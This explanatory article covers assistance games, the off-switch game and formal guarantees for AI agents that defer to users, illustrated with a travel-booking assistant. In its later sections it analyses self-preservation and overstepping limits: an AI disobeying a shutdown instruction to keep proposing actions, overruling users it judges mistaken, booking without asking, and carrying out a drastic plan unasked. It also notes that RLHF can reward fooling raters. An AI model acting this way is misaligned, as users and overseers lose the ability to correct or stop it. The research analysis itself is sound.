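# AI systems designed to defer to their users and to act boldly only when confident of their wishes

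## What would a guarantee against rash action say?

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions on a person's behalf, such as sending messages or making payments. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, have proposed several designs for agents with a mathematical guarantee against rash action. Such an agent defers when it is unsure what its user wants, leaving the decision to a human by asking, waiting for approval or handing over control. It adapts to the user gradually and takes large or irreversible steps only when the evidence is strong. The guarantee is a theorem of the form "if these assumptions hold, the chance of harm from rash action is at most some stated amount". How useful it is in practice depends on how well the assumptions fit the real world.

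Many consumers already use agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots to make purchases, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). On 11 November 2026 United Airlines banned agents from booking flights, which requires the customer's payment credentials. Its worries included unintended purchases, according to Bot Mutiny's *United Bans AI Agents; OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Two days later OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature in which the user reviews every purchase and approves it with a check such as a fingerprint. Visa and OpenAI plan looser controls that would let users set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), although Visa told Fortune (2026) that it expects users to approve most agent purchases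 at first.

An agent that asks about everything is safe but makes work for the user, and a spending cap applies equally to a €150 ticket the user wants and one they don't. Designs with guarantees are meant to produce an agent that asks less as it learns more, with a proof that the risk stays bounded while it learns.

### A travel assistant

Suppose a travel assistant has access to its user's email and bank account. The user writes that a cousin is getting married in Lisbon in May and asks the assistant to arrange the trip. The assistant can draft an itinerary, which the user can delete if it is poor. It can book a refundable room, which the user can cancel until the hotel's deadline. It can buy a non-refundable ticket, but if the date is wrong, the user loses the fare. It can also move savings into the current account to pay for the trip. If the savings come from a fixed-term deposit, this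 may cost the user interest that moving the money back would not restore.

Larger payments are not always harder to reverse. A €12 museum ticket may be non-refundable, while a €2,000 block of hotel rooms may cost nothing to cancel. It is also hard to know in advance which payments a user can get back. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protection after an agent's mistake as murky. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises research by the AI company Anthropic in which most agent actions were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction, such as messages to outside recipients, had irreversible consequences. Software engineering dominated that sample, so the finding may not carry over to travel. If it does, an assistant that can recognise the few irreversible steps could defer to the user on those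 and take the rest without asking.

At each step the assistant can act, ask or do nothing. Acting may be a mistake. Asking takes the user's time, and a user who gets forty questions about one trip may start approving them unread. Doing nothing can also hurt the user, because fares rise and the last seats sell. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, note that if the only aim were to avoid failure, people could leave the system switched off. A theorem against rash action is therefore worth little without a result about usefulness, for instance that the assistant's questions become rarer over time.

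### The trouble with a fixed objective

One alternative to all this asking is to give the assistant the user's goal and let it act on that. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "standard model" of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine chooses actions that can be expected to achieve it. Russell thinks the model breaks down outside the laboratory because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. If the objective is to reach Lisbon by Friday noon as cheaply as possible, the cheapest plan may involve a night on an airport floor and a return flight during the ceremony. The user did not rule these out because a human travel agent would have known to avoid them.

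Adding a line for each omission helps only with the omissions someone has thought of, and the problem gets worse as machines become more capable. Russell argues that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective will act in advance to secure it by acquiring resources and defending itself against interference.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) turn part of this worry into a theorem. For objectives that score only outcomes, they give a lower bound on how much information about the designer's wishes the objective must contain before a highly capable agent can pursue it safely. The bound multiplies roughly the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome by the number of safe outcomes the designer has to list before one turns out to be attainable. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, they suggest terabytes for a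 single outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions.

The proof assumes that the value of one outcome can't be used to predict the value of another. An extended version allows such predictions, but only within fixed clusters of outcomes. Real wishes are more closely related than that. For example, a user who hates night buses probably hates night ferries. Marklund and colleagues also leave open whether the danger extends to systems that developers train and then freeze. The theorem is better evidence of how a fixed objective could lead to disaster than of how likely it is to do so.

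Russell's remedy is a machine that aims only to realise human preferences, starts out uncertain what they are, and treats human behaviour as the evidence about them. The formal version is an assistance game, in which the human and the AI both aim to maximise the human's utility, but only the human knows at the start what it is. Uncertainty alone changes little, since an agent that can never learn more may as well maximise the average of the possible objectives. The prospect of more evidence gives the agent a reason to ask or, in a model known as the off-switch game, to let a human turn it off.

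### Terms, with one calculation

A policy is a rule that determines which action to take in each situation, or the probability of taking each action. "Book the cheapest refundable room, and ask before any payment above €200" is a policy. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the user. A well-timed trip might score 10 and a missed wedding −50.

A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to its hypotheses before it has seen some evidence, and a posterior is the set that it gives them afterwards. Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 70% that its user cares most about price and 30% that the user cares most about flexibility. It then finds in the mail that the user paid extra for a refundable room on an earlier trip. Say that flexibility-minded users do this 80% of the time and price-minded users 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula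 for such updates, the posterior probability of flexibility is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%.

A second, independent choice of the same kind raises it to about 87%. The stakes determine whether that is enough for the system to buy a more expensive, flexible fare without asking.

The calculation is misleading if the truth is missing from the list. Perhaps the user's employer paid for those rooms and allows only refundable ones. The assistant gave that hypothesis zero probability, so no amount of mail can raise it, and each new receipt makes the assistant more confident in a mistaken conclusion. Several of the proofs assume realizability, which means that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers.

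The assistant may also have the wrong world model, which is a hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions. For example, it might believe that a certain airline refunds any ticket within 24 hours. If the airline doesn't, the assistant could lose the fare even though it knows exactly what its user wants.

Many guarantees compare the agent with something more trustworthy, such as a mentor or a baseline policy. A mentor is a trusted human or policy that the agent can ask to choose or demonstrate an action. Here it could be the user or an experienced travel agent. A baseline policy is known, acceptable behaviour, such as the way the user has booked trips for years, and researchers measure how far the AI departs from it.

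Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, including smaller incidents such as a serious medical error. Regret is how much worse an agent does than a chosen standard. The paper defines it as the mentor's chance of getting through the whole period without catastrophe, minus the agent's. If the mentor is a travel agent with a 99% chance of getting through a year of bookings without catastrophe, and the assistant's chance is 97%, the regret is two percentage points.

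### The parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a guarantee from three components: a safety specification, which describes acceptable effects mathematically; a world model; and a verifier, which supplies the proof. The guarantee may offer certainty within the model or only limit the probability of failure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also allows for both. Theorems are easier to compare when the event, the probability, the period, the standard of comparison and the assumptions are separated.

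The event is whatever the theorem rules out. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, let the user define it. In their diabetes example, it is an increase in low blood sugar. Their method doesn't protect against harms the user never considered. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, cover events that have never happened before, whether or not the designers can describe them. Harm can also come well after the step that causes it. In Bajcsy and Fisac's example, a car accelerating towards stationary traffic hasn't crashed yet, but soon braking won't prevent it. Similarly, moving savings on Monday may do no damage until the rent is due on Wednesday. The event therefore has to include situations in which harm has become unavoidable.

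Thomas and colleagues require an acceptable result with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that the user chooses. The randomness is in the data the algorithm learns from. If δ is 0.05, at most one learning run in twenty, on average, would return a policy that is worse on the user's measure. This does not guarantee that 95% of days under the new policy will go well.

Small risks at each step add up over the period a guarantee covers. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. A policy that is provably safe within the model then stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Total harm can also grow while the average error rate falls. An assistant that ruins 100 of its first 10,000 bookings and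 200 of its first 40,000 has halved its error rate, but the 200 fares are still lost. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total excess chance of catastrophe, not just the average per step, to approach zero.

The simplest promise is that the assistant never causes harm, but an assistant that needed to be certain of this would never book a flight, because any flight may strand its passengers. Philip Thomas, quoted in UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, gives the example of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose laws require certainty that no human will come to harm and so leave them paralysed by indecision. A more modest promise is that the assistant will probably do no worse than the user would have done.

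Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) prove a result of this relative kind in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their agent imitates a human demonstrator and sometimes asks her to choose, more often when its plausible models of her make different predictions. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, the theorem limits how likely it is under the imitator. Their toy example is a travel agency whose clients leave once the restaurant recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 20 simulated runs of 32,768 timesteps each, the imitator asked the demonstrator to choose about 487 times on average, and no client left. The simulation favours the method because the true demonstrator is one of the imitator's roughly half a million candidate models.

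With a relative guarantee, designers don't have to list every harm, because the guarantee covers whatever the demonstrator reliably avoids. But it also allows the demonstrator's usual mistakes. If the user regularly forgets to check visa rules, an assistant that forgets equally often meets the standard, because it does no worse than the user.

Every theorem depends on assumptions. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that can learn only by trying things cannot tell whether an untried action will turn out wonderfully or disastrously. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit beliefs can still be false, and even accurate predictions do not guarantee safe decisions. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*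 that errors in memory, evaluation or execution can also lead to unsafe ones.

| Result | Event | Probability | Period | Standard of comparison | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | More of a harm that the user has defined | At most δ | One learning run | A limit set by the user, such as the current policy's record | The test data resemble later use |
| Cohen and Hutter | The agent causes something unprecedented | At most δ | The agent's lifetime | What has happened before | The true environment is among the agent's world models |
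| Cohen and colleagues | Anything unlikely under the demonstrator | A limit that depends on the demonstrator's own risk | The whole run, without resets | The demonstrator | The demonstrator's policy is among the candidates |
| Plaut and colleagues | Irreparable harm | Excess risk approaches zero as the period grows | The whole period | The mentor | Safe actions carry over to similar situations; the mentor's policy is learnable |
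| Bajcsy and Fisac | Violation of a critical human need | Zero within the model | All future time | None | People act within the allowed range; the monitor predicts correctly |

Researchers have pursued such guarantees in seven ways. In Russell's assistance games, the agent starts out uncertain about the user's wishes and treats the user's actions as evidence of them. An agent with a confidence threshold acts without asking only when it is sure enough, given the stakes. Other agents can turn to a mentor, like the algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), which mostly follows a default method but asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and Hutter make their agent wary of novelty by having it judge each plan by the worst of the world models it still finds plausible. Marklund and colleagues discuss keeping an agent near a baseline policy as a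 remedy for misspecified objectives. Thomas and colleagues use algorithms that test a proposed change on separate data and return "no solution found" if it fails. Bajcsy and Fisac use a separate monitor that blocks an action unless a fallback policy could still keep the user safe afterwards.

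## Why would an AI that is unsure of its user's wishes choose to ask?

An assistant may ask because its designers gave it a rule, such as "confirm every payment above €200". In an assistance game, the AI instead tries only to get the best result for its user, so it asks when asking serves that aim better than acting or doing nothing. Its designers then don't have to foresee every situation that calls for a question.

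### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the game its standard form. It has two players, a human and an AI, and the following parts:

- a set of states of the world, which both players can see
- a set of actions for each player
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a parameter θ, which describes what the user wants and which only the user sees
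- a reward for each step, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ
- a prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

At each step, the user and the AI both see the state, choose an action and see what the other did. They share the same reward, but only the user can see how large it is. If the AI could see it too, it could work out θ from the rewards it received.

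For the travel assistant, the state includes the bookings made so far and the money in the account. θ might describe how the user weighs price against comfort and flexibility. The user can write emails and approve or cancel bookings, and the assistant can search, ask questions and pay.

The AI's payoff is the user's utility, so it tries to satisfy the user's tastes rather than adopt them. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behavior, can confuse the two. An AI that watches someone's morning routine and adopts the goals it infers would try to drink coffee itself, whereas in an assistance game it would make coffee for the person.

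The AI's payoff also differs from the user's approval. Developers train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate responses and the model learns to produce highly rated ones. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that this rewards a model for fooling the raters. In an assistance game, a user who happily approves a bad hotel still has a bad stay, which lowers the AI's payoff as well as the user's.

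### Teaching and asking as good play

The user and the AI share a payoff, so the user gains from teaching and the AI gains from learning, even though neither is a goal of the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example about office supplies. The user goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The AI watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the user and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The AI at first treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

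A user with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples, valuing each at 0.51 and each paperclip at 0.49. If she thinks only about her own step, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. An AI that takes this choice at face value infers that she likes staples much more than paperclips and makes 90 staples, worth 45.90 to her. If she makes one of each, the AI infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own step but raises the total from 46.92 to 51.00, as Russell's slides for the Future of Life Institute (2019) show.

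In the best joint plan, the user makes one paperclip and one staple whenever the resulting total of 51 is greater than both 92θ, the total from making only paperclips, and 92(1 − θ), the total from making only staples. That happens when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A user who ignored the AI would have a reason to make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a user who steered a robot around a grid to show it where the rewards were. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the robot did better afterwards when the user chose a route to inform it than when the user collected as much reward as possible. To collect the most reward, the user went straight to the highest-scoring spot and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the map. The experiment had no human participants, so it is evidence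 that teaching helps the robot, but little evidence of how well people teach. On the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell argued that people change how they act when they know a machine is learning from them.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking example to show how an AI can act well when it is unsure what its user wants. The user wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes) but can't tell the AI which. The AI could prepare the meat, which both recipes need, and watch what the user does. If the user prepares bread, the AI adds the second unit of bread, and if the user prepares tomatoes, it adds more tomatoes.

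The travel assistant can do something similar. A list of flights to Lisbon will be useful whatever its user's taste in hotels, so the assistant can draw one up straight away. The choice between a cheap fixed ticket and an expensive flexible one depends on θ, so the assistant has a reason to find out more before choosing. Asking a question is an action in the game that uses up a step, and it is worthwhile when different answers would lead the assistant to do sufficiently different things.

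Asking is useful only if the answer can arrive before the AI has to decide. Once the AI can learn nothing more, it acts on the average of its beliefs. In the office-supplies example, an AI that has learned only that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with every value equally likely, makes staples, just as it would if it knew that θ was 1/6.

### Planning with a hidden goal

In a two-player game, each player's best action usually depends on what the other knows and intends, and finding the best joint plan can be extremely hard. Assistance games are easier because the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that any such game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single decision-maker who can't see part of the situation. A doctor choosing tests and treatments for an undiagnosed illness faces the same kind of problem, with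 the illness in place of θ.

To play optimally, the AI therefore needs only the current state and its posterior over θ, not its full history. The travel assistant could read ten years of mail, update its probabilities, and then base its choices on only those probabilities and the current bookings.

In the reduction, an imaginary coordinator plans for both players. The coordinator doesn't know θ, so it picks an action for the AI and a rule for the user, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of recipes. In the cooking example, each player can prepare one of three ingredients or do nothing at each step. With two recipes, the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 combinations to consider at each step. With ten, it has 4¹⁰ × 4, or more than four million.

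Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid most of this work. Since the user knows θ, a planner can calculate her best response to any plan the AI might follow instead of searching through all her possible rules. It then has to consider only the AI's four options at each step, however many recipes there are. This reduced the computation for exact methods by several orders of magnitude. The method also works for a user who makes mistakes, provided the planner is given the relationship between each action's value to her and the probability that she takes it.

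However, nobody can program the user to follow the coordinator's rule, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) studies users whose actions serve purely as signals to the AI. These signals can let the AI learn as fast as possible, but the results can be arbitrarily bad if the AI interprets them differently from how the user meant them. A user might forward an old hotel receipt to mean "somewhere like this", while the assistant takes it to mean "I have already stayed here". Designers can instead fix a model of how users behave and compute the AI's best response to it, which again means solving a POMDP, but the quality of the AI's choices then depends on how accurate that model is.

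Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that assistance games are mainly a tool for analysis. He doubted that building an AI system as the solution to one would, on its own, do much to reduce the most extreme risks, because methods for tracking uncertainty about goals were too weak for systems advanced enough to pose them.

### The off-switch game

In the simplest assistance game about deference, the AI makes one decision and the user makes at most one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced this game to study whether an AI would let a person turn it off. An AI with a fixed objective usually has a reason to resist.

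The AI is considering an action a, such as booking a particular hotel. The action has utility U for the user. The user knows U, and the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI moves first and has three choices:

1. It can act at once, bypassing the user. The payoff is U.
2. It can propose the action and wait. If the user approves, the AI goes ahead and the payoff is U. If the user switches the AI off, the payoff is 0.
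3. It can switch itself off. The payoff is 0.

The model covers any case in which an AI could leave a decision to a person. For an assistant that books travel, being switched off may only mean that the user rejects its proposal.

Let π(U) be the probability that the user approves an action with utility U, and let E stand for the expected value, the average weighted by the AI's probabilities. The AI's incentive to defer is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

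Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

The AI does best by waiting when Δ is positive. Theorem 1 assumes a user who approves exactly the actions that help, so π(U) is 1 when U is zero or more and 0 when U is negative. With such a user, Δ is never negative. If the AI assigns some probability to the action helping and some to it harming, Δ is positive, and waiting is the only optimal choice.

The proof takes a few lines. E[U] is the sum of a contribution from the cases in which the action helps and a contribution from the cases in which it harms. If the AI acts at once, it gets both. If it waits, the user's veto replaces every harmful case with 0 and leaves the helpful cases alone. Waiting is therefore worth

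P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0],

which is the probability that the action helps, times its average utility when it does. This is at least E[U], because the harmful cases could only have lowered the total. It is also at least 0, because nothing negative is left in it. So it is at least as large as the better of the two. If both kinds of case are possible, it is strictly larger than either.

The same inequality also removes the AI's reason to seek its own shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three requirements for an AI with an off switch: people must be able to turn it off safely, it must neither block the switch nor force someone to press it, and it must do its job well the rest of the time. Rewarding an AI for being off could meet the first requirement but break the second, since the AI might then provoke a shutdown.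 The off-switch game avoids this problem because waiting for the user's decision is at least as good for the AI as switching itself off. An earlier proposal by Nate Soares and colleagues adjusted the AI's utility function directly and could at best make the AI indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off, whereas uncertainty about U gives it a reason to keep the switch working.

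U can be uncertain even if the AI understands its user's tastes perfectly, because the user may know a fact the AI lacks, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note. For example, the cousin may have telephoned last night to say that the wedding has moved to Porto. The AI couldn't learn this from past bookings, but if it proposed booking in Lisbon, the user would tell it.

### Booking a hotel

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an example from Russell's 2019 book in which an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. The assistant thinks the hotel's utility for the user is equally likely to be any value from −40 to 60. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 10, and doing nothing has a utility of 0, so an assistant that couldn't ask would book.

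If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that the utility is positive and the user approves. The average in those cases is 30. There is a 40% chance that the user says no, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18,

and the incentive to defer is 18 − 10 = 8. The same figure comes from looking at the bookings that the user would veto. They have a 40% chance of occurring and an average utility of −20, so a veto saves 0.4 × 20 = 8 on average.

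If the assistant is more confident and puts the utility between −10 and 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The incentive to ask has shrunk to 0.5. The assistant still does slightly better by asking, although it is 90% sure the user would say yes. But the time the question takes, or the chance of a wrong answer, could easily outweigh so small an advantage.

The incentive to ask depends on the size of the possible loss as well as its probability. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure it has the right wedding date and, as before, a well-timed trip is worth 10 and a missed wedding −50. Buying the ticket outright is worth 9.4 and asking first is worth 9.9, a difference of 0.5. If a wrong date meant only a small cancellation fee, with a utility of −1, the difference would be 0.01, and the assistant would have one-fiftieth as much reason to ask.

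### A user whose answer is random

The theorem relies on a connection between the user's answer and U. Suppose instead that the AI treats the user's decision as random noise, like a power cut. It believes that the user will approve with probability p whatever the action is worth. Waiting is then worth

p × E[U] + (1 − p) × 0.

This is always between E[U] and 0, so it can't be better than both. The AI can do at least as well by acting at once if E[U] is positive, or by switching itself off if E[U] is negative.

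The table applies this to the hotel. In the last column, the user approves as often as in the previous column, but at random. The last row adds a hotel that looks like a bad choice on average.

| Range of possible utility | Book outright | Do nothing | Ask a user who knows | Wait for a random answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 6 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 0 | 40.5 | 36 |
| −60 to 40 | −10 | 0 | 8 | −4 |

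In the first row, both users approve 60% of the time. Asking the user who knows is worth 18 because she says yes to the good hotels. Asking the user who answers at random is worth only 6 because random answers block good and bad hotels alike. In the last row, an assistant that couldn't ask would do nothing, so asking is worth 8 because the user may approve a booking that the assistant would have dropped.

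Even an AI that is quite unsure of its user's wishes has no reason to defer unless it believes that the user's decisions carry information about those wishes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes this explicit by treating the user's stated preferences as messages from which the AI learns her utilities.

### The value of free information

The off-switch theorem closely resembles a result about evidence that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good considered someone who must choose between several actions and can first make an observation without losing any utility by doing so. He proved that observing first gives at least as high an expected utility as choosing straight away. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician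 Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by the statistician Leonard Savage.

In symbols, if the possible observations are E₁, E₂ and so on, then

Σ P(Eₖ) × max E[utility | Eₖ] ≥ max E[utility],

where each maximum is over the available actions. The right-hand side is the value of the action that looks best now. That action is still available after any observation, so someone who observes first can always match the right-hand side by ignoring what they saw. They do strictly better if some observation would give them good reason to choose differently.

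In one of Hosiasson's examples, a photographer must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures that will work only in fine weather. Suppose the trip is worth 10 in fine weather and −6 in rain, staying at home is worth 0, and each kind of weather has a 50% chance. Going without a forecast has an expected value of 2. With a free forecast that is right 80% of the time, the photographer goes only if it predicts fine weather, and the expected value rises to 3.4. If the forecast is right only 55% of the time, the trip is worth taking even when rain is predicted, so the photographer goes regardless and the forecast adds no value.

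In the off-switch game, the user's decision serves as the forecast. The AI learns from it whether U is positive or negative, which is all it needs to know to decide whether to act. Good's theorem assumes that the observation is free and does not change the available actions or their utilities. It also assumes that the person choosing maximises expected utility and is certain that they will update by Bayes' rule.

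Neth points out that deferring is not quite the same as learning, because an AI that defers has to do what the user decides, while the photographer can ignore the forecast. The difference matters when the signal is poor. If the photographer had promised to obey the 55% forecast, the expected value would fall from 2 to 1.4, which is worse than having no forecast. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the promise takes away the option of going when the forecast is for rain. An AI loses nothing by being bound to a user who approves exactly the actions that help, since it would want to follow every answer anyway, but it may lose something if the user sometimes errs.

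### Why more uncertainty is not always better

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how an AI's incentive to defer changes when its beliefs about U follow a bell curve. The incentive grows as the curve widens and shrinks as its centre moves away from zero in either direction. A designer could therefore make an AI more deferential by having it treat what it learns about the user as less reliable than it really is.

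They then simulated this for a population of customers, each of whom gives the AI noisy evidence of how much they value an action. The customers got the most value when the AI's uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Uncertainty beyond that made the AI more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. An AI that learns too little from the evidence is worse at picking which action to propose. A travel assistant that gave almost no weight to its user's past bookings would ask before every purchase, but it would keep proposing hotels the user doesn't want.

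## When does uncertainty fail to make an AI defer?

The off-switch theorem applies to a single decision under certain conditions. The user approves exactly the actions that help her, answering takes her no time or effort, and she knows everything relevant that the AI knows. The AI maximises expected utility and correctly models how she answers. If any of these conditions fails, an AI that is unsure what its user wants may still calculate that it is better to act without asking.

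### A user who makes mistakes

If a toddler alone in a self-driving car presses the off switch on a motorway, the car should keep driving, because the press gives almost no evidence of whether stopping would be good for the child. Adults know more, but they still misread proposals, tap the wrong button and turn down things they would have enjoyed.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an AI should consult a user who errs. Their answer depends on five numbers:

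- p, the probability that the action helps
- G, the average gain when it helps
- L, the average loss when it harms
- r, the probability that the user approves a helpful action
- s, the probability that she refuses a harmful one.

Acting at once is worth pG − (1 − p)L. Asking is worth prG − (1 − p)(1 − s)L. (The printed theorem has a slip in the last term, but the proof has it right.) Acting without asking is therefore better than asking when

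p(1 − r)G > (1 − p)sL.

The left side is what the user loses by refusing good actions, and the right side is what she saves by refusing bad ones. If she approves everything, r = 1 and s = 0, so both sides are zero. Asking her then gives her no protection, but the AI has no reason to bypass her either, because only her refusing good actions would give it one.

Neth applies the same reasoning to the hotel whose utility lies between −10 and 90. Suppose the user's answer is misleading with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. Refusing a hotel she would like loses 0.9 × ε × 45 on average, while refusing one she would dislike avoids an average loss of 0.1 × (1 − ε) × 5. If ε is above about 1.2%, the first amount is larger and the assistant does better by booking without asking. An answer could mislead because the assistant mishears it, or because the user is lying or deceiving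 herself about what she wants.

An assistant that is less sure about the hotel can tolerate many more mistakes, and one that is surer can tolerate almost none:

| Range of possible utility | Gain from asking a user who never errs | Error rate above which booking without asking is better |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 0.005 | 0.01% |

However rarely the user errs, there is some level of confidence at which the AI stops asking her.

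These thresholds apply only if she is as likely to misjudge a wonderful hotel as a barely acceptable one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead used a model in which she approves an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is what the action is worth to her and a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 5, she approves an action worth 10 about 88% of the time and an action worth 1 about 55% of the time, so most of her mistakes involve actions worth close to zero and do little harm. If the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, she would answer wrongly about 6% of the time, and the assistant would still do slightly better by asking.

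Designers could restore full deference by making the AI assume that its user never errs. But Freedman and Gleave (2022) point out in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that if the user then approved a plan without noticing that it would cause harm, the AI would conclude that she wanted the harm. Neth adds that an AI that understood human psychology so poorly would do badly at many real tasks, so developers would be unlikely to use it for anything important.

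### More than one decision, and questions that cost something

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so an AI that switches off gives up no later chance to be useful. Freedman and Gleave consider a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions. The AI proposes the first action, and the user tells it to switch off. It now knows that the first action is harmful, but the second might be good and there are 99 rounds left. It does best by staying on, doing nothing this round and proposing the second action in the next. A travel assistant in this position would not book the hotel its user had rejected, but it would disobey her instruction to switch off and stay on to suggest another hotel.

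One suggested fix is to give the user a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the AI running. A user who thinks a later proposal might be good would choose "wait", so if she chooses "off", the AI can infer that nothing else it might do is worth more than zero, and it no longer gains by staying on. This works only if she can judge all the AI's future options, which is much harder than judging one hotel.

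Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes as plans get longer, so they suggest asking them to approve short, simple actions one at a time. A reader objected in a comment on their post that small actions are not always easy to judge. For example, someone could be asked to approve every bit a computer sends over the internet and have no idea what the bits mean together.

Many small questions also take up the user's time. Freedman and Gleave give the example of a household robot that, before picking up a mug or rinsing a plate, asks whether it should switch off. If the AI takes the user's time into account, its best policy is to act without asking when it is fairly sure, as most users would want when it is booking a refundable room. It may still switch off whenever its user tells it to, so Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility (openness to correction and shutdown)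 as a matter of degree.

### When the AI has nothing left to learn

An AI that has learned everything it expects to learn from its user has no further reason to listen to her. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. It can arise even when the AI is still uncertain what she wants, as long as it expects that no answer of hers would change its choice.

If the AI knows U exactly, it can predict how a perfectly rational user would respond, so proposing the action and taking it are worth the same. Acting is then better if asking has even a slight downside, or if there is any chance that she refuses by mistake. The AI gives an order to stop no more weight than any other answer. If it already expects her to give such orders by mistake now and then, one more may not change its estimate of U enough to make it stop.

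One reply is that such an AI may be right to act. It aims to maximize the user's utility, so it has a reason to keep asking her questions as long as the answers might improve the outcome enough to justify asking. When the stakes are high, that could mean a very long period of study. If it still overrules her after that, it does so because overruling her is better for her, as with the toddler in the car. Neth reports that Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that an AI should not always defer to people who are behaving irrationally.

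This reply holds only if the AI has a sound prior over what its user might want and a sound account of how her wishes lead to her behaviour. Suppose an assistant believes that its user taps the wrong button 5% of the time, independently on each occasion. It proposes three flights and she refuses all three. If it initially gave a one-in-a-thousand chance that she won't fly at all, that chance rises to about 2% after the first refusal, 27% after the second and 87% after the third. If its designers left that possibility out, the assistant has to treat every refusal as a slip, however many there are. Neth cites Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) on failures of deference caused by misspecified models.

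Neth argues that this undermines the original appeal of the off-switch game, which was that designers could get the AI's goal wrong because the AI would let people correct it. If deference depends on the AI's prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth uses Russell's example of an AI considering a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident that people would accept this trade-off, and knows that their answers are sometimes misleading, it may carry out the plan without asking.

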